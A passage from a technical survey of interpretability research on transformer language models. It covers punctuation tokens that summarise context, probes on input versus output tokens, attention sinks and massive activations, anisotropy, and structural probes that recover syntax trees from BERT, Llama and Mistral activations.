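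Swapping the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the preference by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the two commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas contributed about as much as the words that expressed the preference. In a version with full stops, the effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases when no irrelevant text was added, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens of irrelevant text were added after each phrase.

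The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Pythia initially classified all the selected reviews correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy nearly half as much, to about 82%.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) studied text in general, training a decoder to reconstruct everything before a token from that token's activations alone. In every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined, reconstruction was easiest from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and hardest from nouns. When they deleted punctuation from the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. When they deleted common function words, it fell to 36.5%. The deletions are weaker evidence than the reconstruction, because a question without its function words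 is also harder to understand.

Models vary widely in how much they depend on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three decoders on small logic puzzles and set chosen activations to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. But the puzzles end in a question mark, so in GPT-2's late layers the activation at that token may matter mainly because the model computes its answer there.

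A second test by Chauhan and colleagues better isolates the role of the full stop. They replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the inserted sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% when they made the swap at layer 4, then fell again for swaps at later layers. The swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

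Information can also collect at such a token without the model using it there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the tokens just after it. They then patched in the line-break activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line did have an effect, which shows that these two models were still taking the rhyme from that word.

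### Input and output tokens in five yes/no tasks

The most systematic comparison of token positions is *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, by Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models five kinds of yes/no question, with 5,000 items each: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether it contains a stereotype, whether its reasoning is coherent, whether a scenario fits common knowledge, and whether a statement about a short story is correct. In the grammar task, the model had to accept "The patients care for Adam" and reject "The patient care for Adam".

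For every item, the researchers used linear probes at each layer to predict the correct label from two places. One was the average over the input tokens, meaning the text to be judged without the instruction. The other was the model's "yes" or "no" output. They repeated this with the instruction before the text, with the instruction after it, and with four solved examples in place of an instruction.

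Across these three prompts, probe accuracy on the input tokens varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way, compared with 2.2 for the output tokens. Part of the reason the input tokens varied so little is that an instruction placed after the text can't affect the text's activations. An instruction placed before the text could have affected them, but it added almost nothing that a probe could use. The activations may still have changed in ways that have no bearing on the label.

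To relate the probes to the models' answers, Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It compares every pair of cases and counts how often the case with the higher probe accuracy also has the more accurate answers. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order, and leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Across models, tasks and prompts, $\tau$ was 0.62 for output tokens and −0.15 for input tokens. The two measures therefore ranked about 81% of pairs in the same order for output tokens and about 42% for input tokens, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

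These figures mix easy tasks with hard ones. The researchers also computed the correlation over the individual items within each task:

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Coherent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Statements about a story | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Output tokens were more closely related to behaviour than input tokens in every task. The input correlations are all positive, though, so the overall −0.15 doesn't show that the input activations are unrelated to the answer.

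### Blocking attention to the instruction

Waldis and colleagues then tested the instruction's effect causally. With the instruction first, they blocked attention from either the input tokens alone or all later tokens to the instruction. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Attention to the instruction blocked for | Correct answers | Probe, input tokens | Probe, output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
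| Input tokens only | −4.0 | −0.8 | not given as an average |
| All later tokens | −58.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

On average, the models did not need the instruction while they processed the text, as long as it was available when they answered. Grammar was an exception, where blocking only the input tokens' attention to the instruction lowered accuracy by 13 points. The same block raised accuracy by 6 points on the story task.

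Most of the failures behind the 58-point drop must have been replies in the wrong form. Accuracy fell from about 66% with the instruction first to roughly 8%, while a model that said "yes" or "no" at random would get about half the answers right. Without the instruction, the prompt doesn't specify a "yes" or "no" answer. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the 58 points as an upper limit on the loss of task information.

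Base and instruction-tuned models also differed mainly in their output tokens. Accuracy on the input tokens was nearly the same before and after tuning, rising slightly in the upper layers. The output tokens of the tuned models contained much more information about the correct label, and these models answered more accurately.

Luo and Chatziafratis found a change in attention that could contribute to this gain. They gave models a text followed by one of two questions and recorded how the last prompt token distributed its attention over the text. They measured the difference between the two questions as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |w_j - w'_j|$, where $w_j$ and $w'_j$ are the shares of attention that token $j$ receives under each question. The result is 0 when the attention is identical and 1 when it does not overlap. In instruction-tuned models, this difference stayed near zero through the first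 half of the network and rose somewhere between 40% and 70% of the depth. It was far smaller at every layer in the base versions. Tuned models therefore attend to different parts of the same stored text depending on the question.

### Does the output token just contain the answer?

The correlation of 0.62 could arise just because the probe detects which answer the model gave. At the position of a generated "yes", the initial vector is the vector for "yes". If the activation held nothing else, and the model were right more than half the time, a probe trained to predict the correct label would learn to copy the model's answer. It would then be right exactly as often as the model. The correlation with behaviour would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from the probe that we couldn't learn by reading the reply.

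Waldis and colleagues found that agreement between output probes and behaviour was highest in the early layers, where the identity of the word dominates, and declined in later layers, which supports the objection. The same concern applies to the gain from instruction tuning, because a tuned model answers more accurately and its answer alone is therefore a better clue to the correct label.

The blocking test suggests that the output probes use more than the generated answer. The models' answers became nearly useless by the exact-match standard, yet the output probes lost only 3 points. They may have drawn on the text, which the output tokens could still attend to. But this evidence isn't decisive, because a model that wrote "correct" instead of "yes" would also fail the exact match even though its output still revealed the judgement.

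In another check, the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated question about how often the letter "a" occurs. Probe accuracy for the original label fell by 10 points on the output tokens and by 2 on the input tokens. The output activations therefore depend much more on the question than the input activations do, which would be expected whether they contain only the answer or a fuller judgement. The researchers also reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which lowered the models' scores by up to 20.9 points. This test could have shown which of the two the output activations contain, but the paper describes the effect on the output probes as minor in the text and substantial in a figure caption.

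A cleaner test would hold the answer constant, for example by using only items to which the model replied "yes". A probe that only copies the answer can't separate correct replies from incorrect ones in this subset, so any success would show that the activation contains information beyond the answer.

Alternatively, a researcher can read the activations before the model has written anything. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small nonlinear probes on prompt activations to predict features of the reply that its first word doesn't reveal. These included the reply's length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal in a story, and the multiple-choice answer that would follow an explanation. The probes beat the baselines for four instruction-tuned models and, less clearly, for their base versions. They also worked, with lower accuracy, on datasets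 they weren't trained on.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A request for an essay usually gets a long reply, so a probe could predict length from the kind of request even if the model hadn't planned it. A model can also contain information about its later output without using it. In the rhyme experiments, two of the three largest models contained information about the coming rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

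### Probes for whether a reply follows the instruction

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, came to the opposite conclusion, that the models they tested monitor their compliance with the prompt as they write and don't plan it in advance. They trained probes on three instruction-tuned models to detect whether a reply obeys its prompt, using nine tasks such as writing a set number of words, producing valid JSON (a data format) and writing a positive review. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% on the template tokens before the reply. It rose sharply once the reply began, stayed between 85% and 95%, and peaked at the token that ends the reply.

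The way the researchers built their dataset undermines their claim about planning. They took replies from a fixed pool, and the incorrect ones were correct replies to a different version of the prompt, so a request for five words might be paired with a twenty-word sentence. They then ran the model once over each finished conversation. Because of the causal mask, the activations on the template tokens are the same whether a suitable or an unsuitable reply follows, so no probe on those tokens could distinguish the two cases, however much the model plans.

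The evidence for monitoring is better, but it shows only that the information can be decoded from the model's activations. As the model processes a reply, its activations come to reflect whether the reply fits the request. Rocchetti and Ferrara didn't test whether a model uses this information to correct itself, and much of the text wasn't written by the model.

They also looked for a signal of compliance shared by all the tasks. A general probe trained on all nine tasks averaged 72% in Llama 3.1 8B, 68% in Gemma 2 2B and 63% in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Single-task probes averaged about 76%, 75% and 71% in the same models. They transferred to some related tasks but not to most others. Erasing the directions that one task's probe relied on left most of the other probes unaffected. This is good evidence against a single direction that serves all nine tasks, but the general probes did only modestly worse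 than the single-task probes, so the tasks may share part of a signal. The erasure test measured only the accuracy of other probes, so it doesn't establish which directions the models use when they follow instructions.

To test for planning, researchers need replies that the model wrote itself. Dong and colleagues had such replies, but they always took the most probable next token, so each prompt led to one reply. Chat models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to one reply that obeys the instruction and another that doesn't. The activation at the last prompt token is identical for both, so a probe there can at best predict how often the model will comply.

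## Attention to delimiter tokens and dominant dimensions

BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) measured attention in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, compared with about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly. Decoders send a similarly large share to the first token of the text, whatever it is. In both kinds of model, a few coordinates of the activations are also far larger than the rest. These patterns can mislead anyone who reads attention weights or compares activations.

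### Separators in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that heads at a separator put more than 90% of their attention on the separators themselves. This suggests that separators don't collect a summary of the passage, unlike punctuation in some decoders. If they did, those heads should attend to the whole passage.

Clark and colleagues suggested that an attention head attends to a separator as a way of doing nothing. In one layer-8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. They also used gradients to measure how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's loss on masked words. From layer 5 onward, changes in attention to separators had very little effect. This supports their interpretation, but gradients can't show what would happen if all that attention went elsewhere.

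An attention weight also doesn't measure the size of the vector it multiplies. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that the focus on special tokens shrinks when researchers account for the size of the weighted vectors.

### The first token in decoders

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the same behaviour while trying to save memory in long conversations. When they restricted Llama-2-13B's attention to the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, jumped to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens at the start of the text, almost regardless of what they were.

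Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and trace them to the softmax. If a head's pattern doesn't apply to the current token, the best output may be zero, but the attention weights must still add up to one. With equal weights on 100 tokens, the head would add the average of their value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is instead 7.5 higher than the other 99, it receives about 95% of the weight. If its value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1, the output's length is at most about 0.06, and the head has almost no effect.

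The causal mask in generative models makes the first token a convenient target for attention, because every later token can attend to it. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, and Clark and colleagues point out that separators appear in every input and are never masked during pretraining.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink in certain tasks where the model keeps a default output for most inputs and computes something only when a trigger appears. The sinks disappeared when the softmax was replaced with a function that can return zero for every token. The theorem guarantees only that some heads have a sink, and one trained model had a head that almost ignored the first token.

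### Massive activations

The tokens that act as sinks in decoders usually have extreme activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a coordinate with a value of 2,622 in Llama-2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. They use "massive activation" to mean a single coordinate, not a token's whole vector. At most four of about 40,000 values were massive activations, and these always lay in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared in layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30, and then faded.

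The researchers changed these few values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue:

| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive values set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the input text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant term in a linear equation. They also found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. A head that attends to a sink may therefore still add a small constant, so "doing nothing" is an approximation.

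*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the massive values arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This pushes its activation toward a direction that the feed-forward parts of one or two early layers greatly amplify. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens developed massive values when placed first. Layers near the end of the network cancel these values by adding values of the opposite sign.

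In between, each layer normalizes the activation $h$ before using it, by computing $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. If one coordinate is 2,600 and the rest of the vector has length 20, the rest contributes less than 1% of the normalized vector's length. Attention therefore receives almost the same input for every token with massive values, and heads can learn to give that input a high score.

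This also matters for probes on punctuation. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop has massive values and later ones usually don't, so a study that pools full stops mixes two very different kinds of activation.

### Whether sinks need massive activations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks, massive activations and the dip in entropy appear at the same layers in six decoders. When they prevented the massive values in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads with a sink fell from between 85% and 100% to zero, which is good evidence that the massive values cause the sinks in this model. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers use sinks to limit the mixing, and late layers refine the prediction. The experiment provides less evidence about why a model would benefit from these three stages.

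Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training new models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in the style of Llama on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
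| A gate for each head, computed from the activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One such gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks and massive values can each occur without the other. Extra normalization removed most of the massive values but left the sinks. Leaving short contexts out of the training loss sharply reduced the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are across heads, while the massive values grew tenfold.

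The two results are compatible. The heads of a trained Llama have learned to recognize a sink by its massive values, so removing those values removes the sinks. A model trained without massive values can learn to recognize the first token in another way.

### Architectures with a built-in alternative

A gate gives a head a direct way to switch itself off. In the version that *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes, the model multiplies the head's output $O$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the incoming activations $X$:

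$$\tilde{O} = O \odot \sigma(XW_\theta) .$$

If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which separate gates for each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared across heads left it at 30.1%, close to what Sun, Canziani and colleagues found. Sharing matters because some heads need to be off while others are on. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested two other kinds of gate in a model with 124 million parameters, and both left a sink at the first token.

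Another solution is to add a learned number $s_h$ for each head to the softmax. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes the weights as

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_{\ell \le i}\exp(q_i^{\top}k_\ell/\sqrt{d_h})} ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key, and $d_h$ is their length in numbers. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one, and the remainder contributes nothing. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, this reduced attention to the first token to 0.5%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has such a term, and between 34% and 48% of its attention goes there. The model still discards a great deal of attention, but a researcher who looks for a sink among the tokens of the text will miss it.

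### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

Large coordinates also distort cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's activations also lay in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

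Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which dimensions produce the cone. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so the contribution of dimension $i$ to the similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

All the models in their study had 768 dimensions, but a single dimension accounted for most of the average similarity in several layers:

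| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the largest dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |

XLNet, another transformer from 2019, shows how this works. In its last layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. Take two activations that both have 180 in that dimension and are at right angles in the other 767. The rest of each vector has a length of about $0.77\sqrt{767} \approx 21.3$, so their cosine similarity is

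$$\frac{180^2}{180^2 + 21.3^2} \approx 0.986 .$$

They look almost identical, although they share only one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a body of text:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} .$$

Standardization sets the shared coordinate in the example to zero. If the other dimensions have means of zero and equal standard deviations, the cosine similarity also becomes zero. On real words, standardization brought the similarities closer to human judgments in nearly every layer, and the last layers then matched those judgments about as well as the middle ones. The apparent decline of the last layers in earlier work came largely from a few dimensions.

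### Whether the model needs its largest dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, identified two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381. When they disabled both by setting 48 normalization weights to zero across the 12 layers, BERT's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31.

Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They set one dimension to zero in one late layer, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the dimensions they studied throughout the network. A dimension may matter in earlier layers but have little effect on the final prediction.

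The outlier dimensions do not seem to store anything irreplaceable. Disabling both dimensions in a fine-tuned BERT lowered its score on a sentence-similarity test by 44.1 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, the final score was only 1.6 points lower than normal.

BERT's outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, up to 95% of them in one check, while massive activations in decoders occur at only a few. Standardization can therefore go wrong in a decoder. Suppose one token in 500 has a value of 2,600 in some dimension and the others vary by about 0.5 around zero. The standard deviation is then about 116, and dividing by it leaves almost no variation among the ordinary tokens in that dimension, while the token with the massive value is still 22 standard deviations above the mean. Leaving such tokens out when computing means and standard deviations avoids this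 problem.

### Encoders and decoders across depth

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average activation at each layer and measured how much of the remaining variation lies along the direction of greatest variation. This share was fairly even across the layers of encoders such as BERT, but it peaked in the middle layers of decoders, including chat versions of Llama-2 and Falcon.

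Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's token vectors form the narrowest cone in the last layer. That result used average cosine similarity, which is affected by any offset that all tokens share. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed this offset, but a few tokens with very large activations can still dominate their measure. These massive activations exist mainly in the middle layers, so they probably account for much of the peak that Razzhigaev and colleagues found there, although the study did not test this by leaving those tokens out.

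Dominant dimensions are unlikely to be the only cause of anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the input vectors of words during training. In the decoders Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent words stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two sizes of the encoder EuroBERT, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. The training objective may explain the difference, but EuroBERT's developers also balanced its training data across languages, which reduces the dominance of very frequent words.

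### Attention weights as explanations

Early work on attention often treated the weights as an explanation of the output. In 2019 Jain and Wallace challenged this by showing that they could often find very different attention weights that left a recurrent text classifier's prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, so their results didn't show that a trained model would produce such weights.

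The case against using raw attention weights to measure a token's importance is stronger in decoders because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token in all heads above the bottom two layers. Ranking tokens by attention would therefore often put that token on top, whatever the question. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector helps correct this. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.02 contributes 0.012, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, so the order reverses.

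Even the corrected weights describe only one head in one layer. By the middle of the network, the activation at "author" contains information from other tokens, so attention to it does not necessarily mean that the model is using the word "author". The weights are still meaningful within that head, because a token with a weight of zero sends nothing through it. A researcher can test whether the answer depends on a connection by blocking it and running the model again, as Waldis and colleagues did with attention to the instruction.

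### Heads that follow syntactic relations

Some BERT heads have attention patterns that match grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues took the word that received the most attention from each word, leaving out the special tokens, and compared the result with the grammatical annotation of newspaper text. For each relation they reported the best of the 144 heads and the best rule of the form "always pick the word two places to the left". The examples in the table come from "The author of the book admired the teacher":

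| Relation | Attention goes from | To | Best head | Best fixed rule | Possible in a decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner | the | author | 94.3% | 51.7% | no |
| Direct object | teacher | admired | 86.8% | 40.0% | yes |
| Object of a preposition | of | book | 76.3% | 34.6% | no |
| Subject | author | admired | 58.5% | 45.5% | no |

No single attention head captured grammar as a whole. The best one picked out the right word for 34.5% of all grammatical relations, compared with 26.3% for a fixed rule. A probe that combined the attention of all heads with information about the words reached 77%, so the grammatical information is spread across many heads.

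In three of the four examples, attention runs to a later word, which a decoder's causal mask prevents. A decoder would need a head that attends in the opposite direction, from "author" back to "the". That pattern is harder to detect with this method because each word depends on only one other word but can have several dependents, so a noun may have to divide its attention between a determiner and an adjective. A decoder could therefore score worse on this test even if it handles the relation just as well.

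The test also doesn't show that BERT uses these heads for grammar. Clark and colleagues did not disable the direct-object head and check whether BERT then made more mistakes with objects. The *Primer* notes that many of the heads that matter most for BERT's performance have no interpretable pattern, so a head with a clear grammatical pattern is not necessarily important.

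## Syntax that can be decoded and syntax the model uses

An attention head that links objects to their verbs covers one grammatical relation, while a parse tree links every word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether such trees can be recovered from BERT's activations, although BERT's training data contained no trees.

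### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article about the same work, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" as an example. The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from it.

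The probe is a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a new space. Its estimate of the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their mapped activations,

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimize

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \,\big| ,$$

where $d_T$ is the true tree distance and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$.

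In "Anna sold books", "sold" is linked to both other words. Suppose that each word's activation has only three numbers, (1, 0, 5) for "Anna", (0, 0, 2) for "sold" and (0, 1, 9) for "books", and that $B$ keeps the first two and drops the third.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance, full activations | Squared distance after $B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna, sold | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| sold, books | 1 | 50 | 1 |
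| Anna, books | 2 | 18 | 2 |

To turn the distances into a tree, the researcher connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. The full activations give the links Anna–sold and Anna–books, one of which is wrong. When the distances are computed after applying $B$, the resulting tree has two correct links.

The example also shows why squared distances suit trees. The other two words lie in perpendicular directions from "sold", so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. If every link has its own perpendicular direction, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't always match the number of links. If a verb has three dependents, each pair of dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances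 because they worked better in practice.

They scored the probes by the percentage of correct links in newspaper sentences, ignoring punctuation:

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
| --- | --- |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors with an untrained context layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
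| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT-large scored almost 23 points higher than the untrained layer, which is good evidence that the probe alone doesn't produce the trees. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but mapping them to more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which the squared length of a mapped activation estimates a word's depth in the syntax tree. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe correctly identified the top word of the tree in 90.1% of sentences. They present both probes as tests of the very strict hypothesis that one linear map encodes the distance between every pair of words. A model that fails this test may still represent syntax in another way.

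### Trees in Llama and Mistral

A structural probe measures the distance between words, which is the same in both directions, so it can't tell "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a Polar Probe, which uses the length of $B(h_i-h_j)$ to decide whether two words are linked and the vector's direction to decide how they are linked.

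During training, an additional term in the objective pushes the vectors of two subject links toward a cosine similarity of 1, and those of a subject link and an object link toward 0. Averaging the vectors of each relation $c$ gives a prototype $V_c$. The probe labels a new link with the relation

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_c \big|\cos\!\big(B(h_i-h_j),\, V_c\big)\big| ,$$

and the sign of the cosine indicates which word depends on the other.

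Layer 16 did best in all three models reported in detail. At that layer, the probe found 70.2% of links with the correct relation and direction in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. Adding direction didn't reduce the probe's accuracy at finding the links. In Llama, 128 dimensions out of 4,096 were again enough.

Part of the Polar Probe's success at naming relations comes from parts of speech. The probe scored 95% at distinguishing relations, where chance is 50%, but the raw activations already scored 80%. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that nouns cluster together, as do verbs, so the difference between a verb and its subject is similar across sentences. With a randomly initialized model, the probe scored 50%.

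BERT-large did better than two decoders about twenty times its size. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the causal mask puts a decoder at a disadvantage on this test. In "The old man sleeps", "the" and "old" both depend on "man" and are two links apart. In "The old man the boats", where "old" is the noun, they are one link apart. Llama's activations at "the" and "old" are the same in both sentences, so the probe must get at least one of the distances wrong.

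These scores are averages over ordinary text, where many links join neighbouring words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences that vary one difficulty at a time. Accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs separated them by only three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The probes also did worse on deeply embedded links, and at a depth of ten in natural text they did about as badly as the raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes don't simply track likely word combinations.

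In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. This error was somewhat less common with BERT-large. The probe also did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. According to earlier work cited by Diego-Simón and colleagues, such a match makes language models more confident in the correct verb form. A matching noun can therefore help the model choose its verb while leading the probe to the wrong tree.

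Some of these errors probably come from the probe's training, because most links in its training sentences join adjacent words. The models may also encode trees nonlinearly or represent some sentences wrongly. Accuracy on trees alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Thirty-two models and 67 grammar tests

If models use the syntax trees that probes find to choose grammatical sentences, models with more accurate trees should choose correctly more often. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The set included 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders, but no chat models.

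The behavioural measure was BLiMP, a collection of 67 English tests with 1,000 minimal pairs each. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

For syntax they trained three linear probes: the structural probe, a variant that restricts the matrix to rotating and rescaling the activations, and a probe that predicts the word on which each word depends. They first subtracted each word's initial vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word meaning. They chose the best layer on newspaper text and then applied the probe to the acceptable BLiMP sentences. With one data point per model, they fitted

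$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x ,$$

where $x$ is the probe's share of correct links and $y$ is the model's share of correct choices.

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word on which each word depends | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The best of the three probes explained only about 5% of the differences between models, and none of the slopes was statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself", but none predicted accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

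They doubt even the positive result because a control probe unrelated to syntax predicted how well models handle irregular word forms, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299, compared with 0.268 for the structural probe on anaphor agreement. The control probe predicts the distance between two words in a set of static word vectors.

Comparing averages could hide a connection within each model, so the researchers also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult tests, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that matters, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is roughly what we would expect if the outcomes were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds 60% of the links and a model independently solves 70% of the pairs, they agree in $0.6 \cdot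 0.7 + 0.4 \cdot 0.3 = 54\%$ of cases. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 tests had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate on the pairs the model got right.

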